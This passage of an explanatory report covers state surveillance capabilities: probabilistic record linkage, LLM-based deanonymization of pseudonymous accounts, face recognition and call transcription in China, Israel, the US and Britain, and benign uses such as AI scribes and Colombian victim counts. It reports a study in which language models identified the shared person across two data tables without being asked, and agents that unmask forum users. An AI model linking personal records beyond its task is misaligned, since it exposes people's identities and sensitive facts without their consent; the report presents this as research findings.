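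Finally, the software groups the linked records into a cluster that represents one person. If a court record matches a prison record, and the prison record matches a probation record, all three can end up in the same cluster. A single false link can therefore merge two people's entire histories.

### How much is a matching surname worth?

The score depends on two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. A field that agrees adds a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*), and the weights add up:

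log₂(final odds) = log₂(prior odds) + the sum of log₂(m/u) over the fields

Suppose an official has one record and searches a file of 10 million people in which that person appears once. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are about 1 to 10 million. The values of *m* and *u* below are illustrative.

| Evidence | m | u | m/u | Weight | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
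| None yet | | | | −23.3 | 1 to 10 million |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | 1 to 10,500 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | +14.6 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Postcode agrees | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1,600 | +10.6 | 3,700 to 1 |

Because people move, the postcode has the lowest *m* of the three, but adding it raises the probability of a match from about 70% to 99.97%.

If the postcode is missing, the odds stay at 2.3 to 1. A postcode that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.0005), or about a fifth, which lowers them to about 0.46 to 1. Agreement on a rare name raises the odds more than agreement on a common one. If one person in 100,000 has the surname, instead of one in 1,000, surname and birth date alone give odds of 230 to 1.

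Odds of 3,700 to 1 that a link is correct still leave errors when a government links records on everyone. Among ten million such links, about 2,700 would join two different people.

Users rarely know *m* and *u* in advance. Fellegi and Sunter proposed calculating them from known error rates and name frequencies, or estimating them from the files themselves. Splink estimates them from the files. In effect, it guesses which pairs match, calculates *m* and *u* from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. Users don't have to supply examples of correct links, so an agency can apply the method to files that have never been joined.

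### When the fields are not independent

Adding the weights is valid only if agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely, both among pairs of records from different people and among pairs from the same person.

Families break this assumption. If people with the same surname are ten times as likely as strangers to share a postcode, the true odds in the example are about 370 to 1. Twins who live together agree on all three fields, so the score cannot distinguish them. Redundant fields also inflate the odds. If the official added a city field with an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.02, the calculated odds would rise to about 166,000 to 1, even though the postcode already identifies the city. Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* gives postcode and city as an example of highly correlated fields.

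The damage from assuming that fields are independent depends on the data. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage was "quite robust" to departures from this assumption if the files held enough identifying information. Winkler, in a paper on the optimality of their rule, points out that their proof relies on knowing the true probabilities. In the simulations of *A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (2024), performance declined gradually as two fields became more closely associated. *CVPL* (2026) found far worse performance on data altered to protect privacy, where the Fellegi-Sunter method linked 93% of the records but only 13% of the links were right. Fellegi and Sunter's confidence seems reasonable for ordinary administrative files with several good fields, but it does not extend to deliberately altered data.

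The Ministry of Justice identifies a risk that linkage will be less accurate for some groups, for instance if clerks make more typing errors in their records.

### What do language models add?

For clean files, the old method is already fast and cheap to run. According to its developers, Splink links a million records on a laptop in about a minute and handles more than 100 million on larger systems. Lewisham Council in London used it to find over 500 more families eligible for free school meals and enrol them automatically. In a pilot in Essex, the Ministry of Justice uses it to find the police identity numbers of people on probation, and sends those numbers to the police every day to check for new arrests.

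Traditional linkage compares strings of letters, so it works much less well when the same name is written differently in two files. A name in Arabic script and its English spelling, for example, have almost nothing in common as strings. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested an alternative called EnsembleLink. It uses language models to turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for records with similar meanings. It then uses the embeddings and comparisons of spelling to draw up a short list of candidate matches. Several scoring methods rank the candidates, and a method counts for more if its first choice usually agrees with the others'.

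The table compares the two programs by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of claimed links that are right) with recall (the share of true links that the program finds). F1 is high only if both are high.

| Task | Splink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|
| US voters who changed address, matched to a file of a million | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Names of people, organisations and places in six languages, matched to English | 3.7 | 75.9 |
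| Place names in the same languages, with country and region | 31.8 | 95.1 |
| Occupations from the 1940 US census, matched to standard titles | 26.2 | 53.9 |
| Summaries of US bills, matched to the bills | 0.1 | 94.8 |

Language models barely improve linkage on tidy voter files, but they improve it greatly when the records are foreign names or free text. Splink's developers never meant it for paragraphs, so the last row shows how far linkage has spread but is weak evidence about Splink's quality. EnsembleLink makes mistakes that would matter outside research. When Dasanaike removed the true match for a fifth of the foreign names, EnsembleLink still linked about a third of those names to somebody or something else.

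EnsembleLink needs no blocking, and took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to match 1,000 records against a million. At that rate, matching a million records would take about a week, which is slower than Splink but no obstacle for a government. All its models are free to download and run locally. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve this kind of matching. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, trained a language model to match Indian names across scripts and inconsistent spellings, for the identity checks that financial rules require.

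Models can also fill in fields that nobody recorded. Dasanaike asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to infer religious sect from the names and home areas of Lebanese voters, using equal samples from the seven largest sects. It was right for 66.5% of voters, compared with 14% for random guessing. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive. The study was for social science, but a security agency could use the same method to add sect to its files.

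### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Records can be linked even when neither file contains a name. A person who posts under a pseudonym leaves remarks about jobs, towns and hobbies, and these can serve as fields to match against other records. Until recently, matching on these remarks took either structured data or hours of an investigator's time.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much of this work language models can do. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, so that their identities were known, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its identifications were correct, and it made no identification for the rest. Each attempt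 cost one to four dollars, so a million accounts would cost a few million dollars.

In larger tests without web search, the software had to match one set of profiles to another. The recall figures are for a confidence threshold at which 99% of claimed matches were right.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45% |
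| Match Reddit users' older comments to their later ones | 10,000 | About a third |
| Match Reddit users across film forums, from film opinions alone | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, identified almost nobody in any of these tests. The film result is weak because most users had posted little that the software could match. At 90% precision, the software identified 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

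A bigger pool of candidates makes matching harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 45% with a million, and they advise wide margins of error for such projections. They also considered the case where almost nobody is on the list, which makes face searches of crowds unreliable. In one of the Reddit tests, if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, the software could still keep 90% precision by answering less often, and it would find about 9% of the people who could be found.

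These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to a forum account doesn't mind being identified, and may write more freely than a dissident would. Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should hold up better than recall on ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, dealt with the shortage of known identities differently. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, then asked AI models to name the interviewees. The best five of 15 configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. When the six strongest configurations expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% of their answers were right. Two of the top five used open models, so, as with transcription,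 no supplier could cut off a determined user.

These people had public profiles, so the results are not an estimate for the whole population. Wen and Li also searched 1,250 real anonymised interviews published by the AI company Anthropic and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since there is no list of correct identities to check against, but the gap suggests that the headline rate depends heavily on who is in the sample.

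Deleting names from a text gives little protection to people who are already identifiable. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had named the person, then used standard software to mask names and places. At least one configuration still named the person in 85% of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

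Models sometimes link records about a person without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two small tables with exactly one person in common and asked an ordinary business question that required both. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero but made the models somewhat worse at the task. The tables had only ten rows each, so the test shows a tendency but gives little evidence of how often this happens in real offices.

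### Facts that no single file contains

Linkage uses records that hospitals, shops, phone companies and tax offices already hold, including records from years before anyone thought of joining them. It needs no new observation of anyone, whereas transcription needs a microphone or a wiretap and face recognition needs a camera. People can cover their faces or stay off the phone, but they can't remove their old addresses from databases they don't know about.

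A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. With 25,000 possible birth dates and two sexes, there are 50,000 combinations, so in a postcode with 5,000 residents the chance that nobody else shares yours is about 90%. Movements are even more revealing. In another study that Lermen and colleagues cite, four points in place and time were enough to identify 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

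Joining records can reveal facts that were in none of the originals. In the resident files case, one of the ten test cases, a government combines location data it has bought with its own records. The bought data might list phones by code number, with times and places but no names. The housing register lists names and addresses but not people's movements. A phone that is at one address every night and at one office every working day probably belongs to a particular person in the register. The government can then infer which resident visited an abortion clinic, a mosque or a union meeting, although neither file recorded it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the same concern about AI assembling scattered data.

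Ko and colleagues found this effect in search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent named 10 of the people behind them, and the researchers could confirm each one from public sources. Once a history has a name attached, any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis can be tied to that person.

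Linkage also makes speech and video analysis more useful for surveillance. A transcript that mentions "Maria from the bakery" identifies nobody until something connects it to a business register, and a face match gives only a name, a place and a time. Linking either one to tax, travel and phone records adds it to a file on that person.

The cancer registry and the resident files both depend on linking records, so a technical criterion could separate them only by their output. The Ministry of Justice gives its analysts a table of links without personal identifiers, and a study of cancer survival or a count of war dead could work with something similar. A government that wants to detain people needs their names. But a detailed row can identify a person without a name, as the experiments on anonymous text show, and whoever holds the original files can restore the names at any time.

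## What does a government gain from automated surveillance?

For most of history, a government that wanted to know what people were saying needed other people to listen to calls, follow suspects and file reports. East Germany was an extreme case. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after the Stasi's files. East Germany had about 16.5 million people, so there was one employee or collaborator for every 59 residents. The same ratio in China today would take about 24 million people.

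*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) treats the Stasi as the one exception among traditional surveillance states, whose secret police usually stayed small. Most secret police had to choose whom to watch. Under martial law in Poland in the early 1980s, the authorities tapped telephones openly but lacked the staff to monitor every conversation.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated this limit in dollars. They took a 2012 US Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and calculated what other methods would have cost. They assumed that a federal agent costs $50 an hour and excluded equipment costs.

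| Method of tracking one suspect | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper, two agents | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $30 | $0.04 |

Tracking with the beeper still requires agents around the clock. The GPS device requires them only for the few hours it takes to install and remove it, so it costs about 1/770 as much as the five cars. Bankston and Soltani suggested that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new technique violates reasonable expectations of privacy. The GPS device exceeds that threshold, but the beeper does not.

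Their prices cover collecting information but not reviewing it. For location data the omission hardly matters, because an officer can read a month of movements off a map in minutes. For phone calls, reviewing is most of the work, since an hour of conversation takes an hour to hear. Recording calls became cheap decades ago, but almost no state could afford the 104,000 listeners in the earlier example of ten million phone users.

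### Did earlier mass surveillance fail for lack of analysis?

James Ball, a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks for the Guardian, thinks this gap explains why mass surveillance has mattered less than people feared. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) struggled to justify its programme to Congress because, after spending billions of dollars, it could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Its director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time. Ball argues that language models have removed this obstacle, so only policy and budgets now limit surveillance.

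The donation is a poor example for his argument. It came to light through the NSA's collection of American call records, which list who rang whom, when and for how long. Computers could already search such records without anyone transcribing them. The programme may have found little mainly because terrorists are rare, like the ten wanted people in the crowd of 50,000. Its results are weak evidence of how well the same tools would work against a large protest movement.

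One could tell the two explanations apart by comparing places that all collect a lot of data but differ in how much of it they can analyse. Chinese cities fit this description fairly well, because their police have bought different amounts of cameras and face recognition.

### Cameras with and without face recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They found 28,023 contracts in which police and other security bodies bought from face recognition companies. In one of these, signed in 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

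Police tend to buy face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Cities with a lot of face recognition therefore often have a history of unrest, which makes a simple comparison with other cities misleading.

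Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They tested whether weather that favors protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more face recognition.

Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where police had more face recognition. In a prefecture with an average stock of it, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, but cameras and face recognition together cut the increase by more than half.

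Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs rather than patrols. We would expect this if software had replaced some of the surveillance officers used to do.

Although the weather is close to random, purchases of face recognition are not. A city government that decides to crack down may buy it and also detain organisers, threaten their employers and take other steps that appear in no contract. Beraja and colleagues rule out some other explanations. For instance, face recognition that hospitals, banks and schools bought had no clear effect on unrest, so the pattern is unlikely to arise just because modern, well-run cities have fewer protests. Local leaders' prospects of promotion did not explain it either.

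Other weaknesses are harder to remove:

- The data show what police bought, and nobody observed how they used it.
- The unrest figures come from news reports, and a city that controls protests better may also control reporters better. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that their counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia.
- Unrest is very uneven. The average was 2.4 events per prefecture and quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places probably have a large influence on the results.
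- Some estimates are fragile. The reduction of a quarter just misses the usual 5% level of statistical significance in two of the four versions. The weather-based estimate of how strongly unrest drives purchases is 0.38 with the random seed they chose, but the median over a hundred seeds is 0.24.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI adds to the Chinese state's ability to coerce, but not that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

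A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, comes to a similar conclusion with much better data on cameras. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density by itself had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, though some may have moved a few streets away. These are associations, and the paper measures face recognition through procurement records, as Beraja and colleagues do, so any bias in those records would affect both studies.

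Ball's claim holds up fairly well for video, since unrest fell only where police could also identify the people on camera. The evidence does not cover phone calls, because eavesdropping agencies rarely publish contracts that researchers could count.

Police purchases also sped up the technology's development. Two years after their first contract from a police force in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for shops and other businesses, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. It is therefore harder to treat a skill and its uses separately, because demand for a harmful use can pay for progress in the skill and for its commercial uses.

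### More arrests, slower growth in welfare

Automated analysis can be as simple as linking records by identity number. In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, which connected databases of residents to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If someone on the police blacklist who has been taking complaints to higher officials books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

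*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a dictator cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble, because people who hate the regime hide it. The regime therefore spends money on everyone, for example on welfare, to keep the grumblers from joining the opponents. If surveillance can identify the committed opponents, the regime can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu predicted that counties with better surveillance would make more political arrests and spend less on public services.

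To test this, Xu compared counties before and after they got the new systems with counties that didn't have them yet. In the first phase, about 40 prefectures had finished their databases by 2005. Their counties then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that ended in 2012. The pilot counties held about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The overall average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance.

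The prisoner result is more convincing. The two groups of counties had almost identical trends before the last wave of cameras, past arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, and the result holds when Xu leaves out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing. But an extra 0.1 prisoners in each of 660 counties is only roughly 60 people a year in a country of 1.4 billion. The database is also incomplete, because the US congressional commission that maintains it includes only the cases the commission knows about.

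The spending result has more problems. Security budgets could have risen partly because the new systems cost money to run. Xu used a ministry award for excellent work to identify the prefectures that had finished early, and a police force that wins awards may also be good at getting bigger budgets. The data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The first would mean that the effect on arrests disappeared because the system had worked, and the second that the system becomes less useful over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) similarly argues that monitoring makes Chinese citizens comply with routine rules, but that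 the effect weakens as people get used to it and reconsider how risky it is to disobey.

### Cameras annoy people less than informers do

Informers also made people distrust each other and the government, since any neighbour might report them to get a job or revenge. Xu (2023) tested whether digital surveillance avoids this problem. More than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about a digital surveillance scheme on campus, an in-person one, or neither. Both schemes made students less willing to protest and less confident that others would join them. The in-person scheme also significantly reduced their trust in other people and their belief in the government's legitimacy. The digital scheme reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on legitimacy.

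Students reading about a hypothetical scheme may not behave like people living under a real one, so Xu also used a national survey that was under way when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterwards. People surveyed after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely than those surveyed before, but they trusted each other just as much. The accident and the censorship coincided with the extra surveillance, so their effects are hard to separate, but Xu found that confidence was lower in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

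Governments also point to benefits that many citizens want. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues found that crime fell significantly faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser cameras. To better estimate the cameras' causal effect, they used the number of camera makers already in each city as a source of variation in how many cameras it installed. People in heavily watched cities also reported feeling safer and more satisfied with the government. Their reported satisfaction may partly reflect gratitude for lower crime and partly caution about criticizing the government in a survey.

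The Chinese government encourages people to be grateful for surveillance. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) showed people official messages about it and found that one about caring for children and the elderly raised support for surveillance by almost one point on a seven-point scale. The message also raised support for human patrols, which it hadn't mentioned.

### A million calls an hour

The phone-call search in the ten test cases has a real counterpart. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, was storing phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The system had been running since 2022, and people in the unit described its goal as "a million calls an hour". It usually kept calls for about a month, so officers could review past conversations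 of people who had only just come to their attention. Sources in the unit said the system had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza and was used to find excuses to arrest people in the West Bank when there was no good reason to do so.

According to leaked files, the unit held 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Listening to it all would take 100,000 people a year. A model that transcribes 1,000 hours of audio per processor-hour, like one in the earlier cost table, would need 200,000 processor-hours, or about $400,000 at two dollars each. The cost would be higher in practice because dialect Arabic on phone lines is harder to transcribe than recorded English.

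In September 2025, Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the calls elsewhere. A supplier can make such a system less convenient, but it cannot take away the recordings, the tap on the phone network or the open speech models.

Other agencies reveal much less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, uses leaks, procurement notices and public statements to piece together what British intelligence does. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that they used AI to summarise and to find key information in large amounts of data. They gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI has helped them catch anyone. Privacy International suspects that most intelligence agencies use AI with few guardrails.

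### A face search on an agent's phone

In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government photo collections and returns a name, a date of birth and immigration details. The government already had these collections because it photographs travellers at the border. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens.

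A photo that an agent takes on the street may well have the kind of awkward angle that caused most of the errors in the NIST tests, so it matters how the agent treats a doubtful result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat an apparent match as definitive and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. The Department of Homeland Security describes the app as a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status accurately.

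British police publish more about their results. London's Metropolitan Police use vans that scan passers-by against a watch list. The force reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. This very low rate of false alerts shows that a strict threshold can work on a busy street. The figures don't include how many wanted people walked past without an alert, or how many of the 962 arrests the police would have made anyway.

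### One file on everyone

An extreme use of record linkage is in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' home visits, and flags people for police to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the police app in 2019 and found that people could attract attention by avoiding the front door, using too much electricity or using a phone registered to somebody else.

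Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. Together, these were about two thirds of the people flagged. Chinese officials say that their measures in Xinjiang prevented terrorism.

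In the United States, a presidential order of March 2025 told federal agencies to share data with each other to find waste and fraud. Immigration enforcement soon benefited. ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000, less than 4%. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the handover had broken tax secrecy law. The Department of Homeland Security also rebuilt a tool for checking immigration status so that states could use it to check whole voter rolls against Social Security records. Those records often don't show that a person later became a citizen, so the tool can wrongly flag legitimate voters.

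The American and Chinese cases differ enormously in what happened to the people concerned, but less in their components. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, the British vans and Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, although they had expected the features to vary with the type of government. Police reused administrative data, rules had gaps, and staff skipped the human checks meant to catch mistakes. Sania and colleagues also warn that a patchwork of small systems can be harder to supervise than a central one, because nobody is clearly responsible for it.

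This comparison can show how such systems work, but not how much power they add, because it includes no places without them. All six cases also had enough public documentation in English, so better-hidden systems may look different.

### Who acts on the alert?

Governments repressed people long before these tools existed. Xu describes how King Li, a Chinese ruler in the ninth century BC, had wizards spy on his subjects and killed those who criticised him. A state can also know a great deal and still fall. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was about as large as it had ever been when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The security forces did not stop them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

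An alert achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. In China much of this work falls to local agents, who visit people the police regard as threats, settle complaints and report on their neighbourhoods. Guo interviewed some of them in Shaanxi province in 2023. Many neighbourhoods give each agent ten points a month and deduct one for missing a patrol or a visit, but two to five for letting a complaint turn into collective action. Guo's statistical analysis found that both agents and cameras reduced protests, but only adding agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest.

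That result fits with what Beraja and colleagues found for cameras alone, but it doesn't come from a test of face recognition. It is also a reason to doubt that other countries can get China's results by buying its equipment. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) predicts that authoritarian governments that import Chinese equipment will substantially improve their surveillance, but it attributes China's real strength to the combination of technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which other governments can't import.

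Mistakes take up the same people's time, because false alerts send officers to the wrong address. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli military translation system had confused the Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher with the word for payment, and that the person checking the translation missed the error at first. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not mind such errors.

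Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also stimulate dissent when citizens have access to public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate. The model does not estimate how often surveillance stimulates dissent.

The need for willing agents has always limited rulers, which is one reason to judge a tool by how much human cooperation it replaces. But software can also make agents more obedient. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, Brown University, 2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 Chinese government contracts. Some paid for watching the public, and others for watching local agents, who must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photos to prove that they are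 on patrol.

Cities that introduced this second kind of monitoring had significantly fewer protests afterwards. Zhang argues that it works by letting rulers check whether their agents are patrolling and reporting honestly, which they could not do before. It is also cheaper than mass surveillance and more acceptable to the public. As in the face recognition studies, cities chose when to buy these systems, so part of the drop could come from other measures they took at the same time.

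## Who else benefits from these capabilities?

Hospitals, phone makers, medical researchers and people who investigate governments use the same capabilities as the agencies that search phone calls and scan crowds. If a criterion classified the capabilities themselves as harmful, these four groups would all lose something, and researchers have measured some of those losses.

### Minutes saved in the clinic

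An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested two of them in a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. A third of the doctors got Microsoft's DAX, a third got Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX had no clear effect.

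UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given the AI scribe Nabla became 41 seconds faster per note, while a control group without a scribe became 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds per note, which would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes. But the Nabla group used the scribe in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds in each.

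Other estimates are higher. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. The 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to those who didn't. Mass General Brigham, which helped lead the research, puts that at a 10% reduction. The clinicians were not assigned scribes at random, so the adopters' enthusiasm may account for part of the difference. A randomised trial at UW Health found a saving of 30 minutes a day.

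Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians at an Australian hospital accepted 58% of the drafts unchanged, and that some drafts contained invented material. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes errors at a Dutch clinic, where a scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun.

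Progress on rare words like these would also help an agency search calls for dissidents' names, so slowing that progress would hurt both the clinic and the agency.

The trials measure minutes saved, a convenience for doctors. That is a poor measure of the benefit to a deaf person, who may need captions to follow the conversation at all.

### Faces, walks and vaccinations

Face verification mostly replaces the PIN. One guess at a random four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. In the experiment described earlier, commercial algorithms with a false match rate of one in a million still recognised at least 99% of genuine pairs, so a random stranger is a hundred times less likely to unlock a phone by luck. The advantage is smaller against a close relative, such as a sister, who may look like the owner. Without face verification, people could go back to PINs and fingerprints, but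 they would lose some convenience and security.

Measuring how people walk has clear medical value. In 2011, Stephanie Studenski and colleagues pooled data on 34,485 older adults and found that each extra 0.1 metres per second of walking speed was associated with a 12% lower risk of death. But a stopwatch is enough to measure speed. Software can add details such as step length, or take measurements at home, and neither requires identifying a stranger in a crowd. Clinics would lose very little if a criterion ruled out gait recognition, but more if it ruled out all software for tracking joints.

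Of the three capabilities, record linkage has the strongest medical case. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues in Denmark linked vaccination records to psychiatric diagnoses for 657,461 children and found no higher risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They needed a whole country's records because only about 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis and only about 5% were unvaccinated. A study of 10,000 children would have included roughly five who were both autistic and unvaccinated, far too few to show whether the vaccine affected the risk.

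The Danish researchers did not need sophisticated software, though. Denmark has given every resident a personal number since 1968, so joining two files is a simple lookup. A ban on better linkage methods would not have stopped this study, and would not stop a government with such numbers from building a file on every resident. It would mainly affect people with messy records and no common number, such as those who count the dead after a war.

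### Counting the dead in Colombia

Colombia's state, guerrillas and paramilitaries fought each other for about half a century. In 2016 the government and the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, signed a peace agreement that created a truth commission and a special court. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit of statisticians, helped both estimate how many people had died and who had killed them.

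*Informe metodológico del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG* (Amado, Acero and colleagues, 2022) describes how the commission and the court collected 112 databases from sources including the police, the defence ministry, trade unions, indigenous organisations and victims' associations. Each source had recorded the cases it could reach or cared about, and many victims appeared in several databases, so the team first linked the records to avoid counting anyone twice. The linking covered 12,863,977 records of killings, disappearances, kidnappings, child recruitment and displacement, according to Rozo Ángel and Gargiulo in *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases*.

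The team then dealt with gaps within the records. The linked files contained 374,567 people whose killings definitely belonged to the conflict, and another 104,050 whose killings might have. By leaving out the doubtful cases, the team would have assumed that they resembled the clear ones. Instead, it used a statistical model to fill the gaps with plausible values, repeated this ten times and combined the results, using the spread between versions to measure the uncertainty. This raised the documented total to about 450,666.

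The last step estimates how many victims appear on no list at all, and it works by looking at how much the lists overlap. Suppose a church has a list of 600 victims and the police have a list of 500, with 300 people on both. The police list contains half of the people on the church list. If it also contains half of all victims, there were 1,000 victims, and 200 of them are on neither list. In general, for lists of *n₁* and *n₂* people with *m* in common,

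total ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

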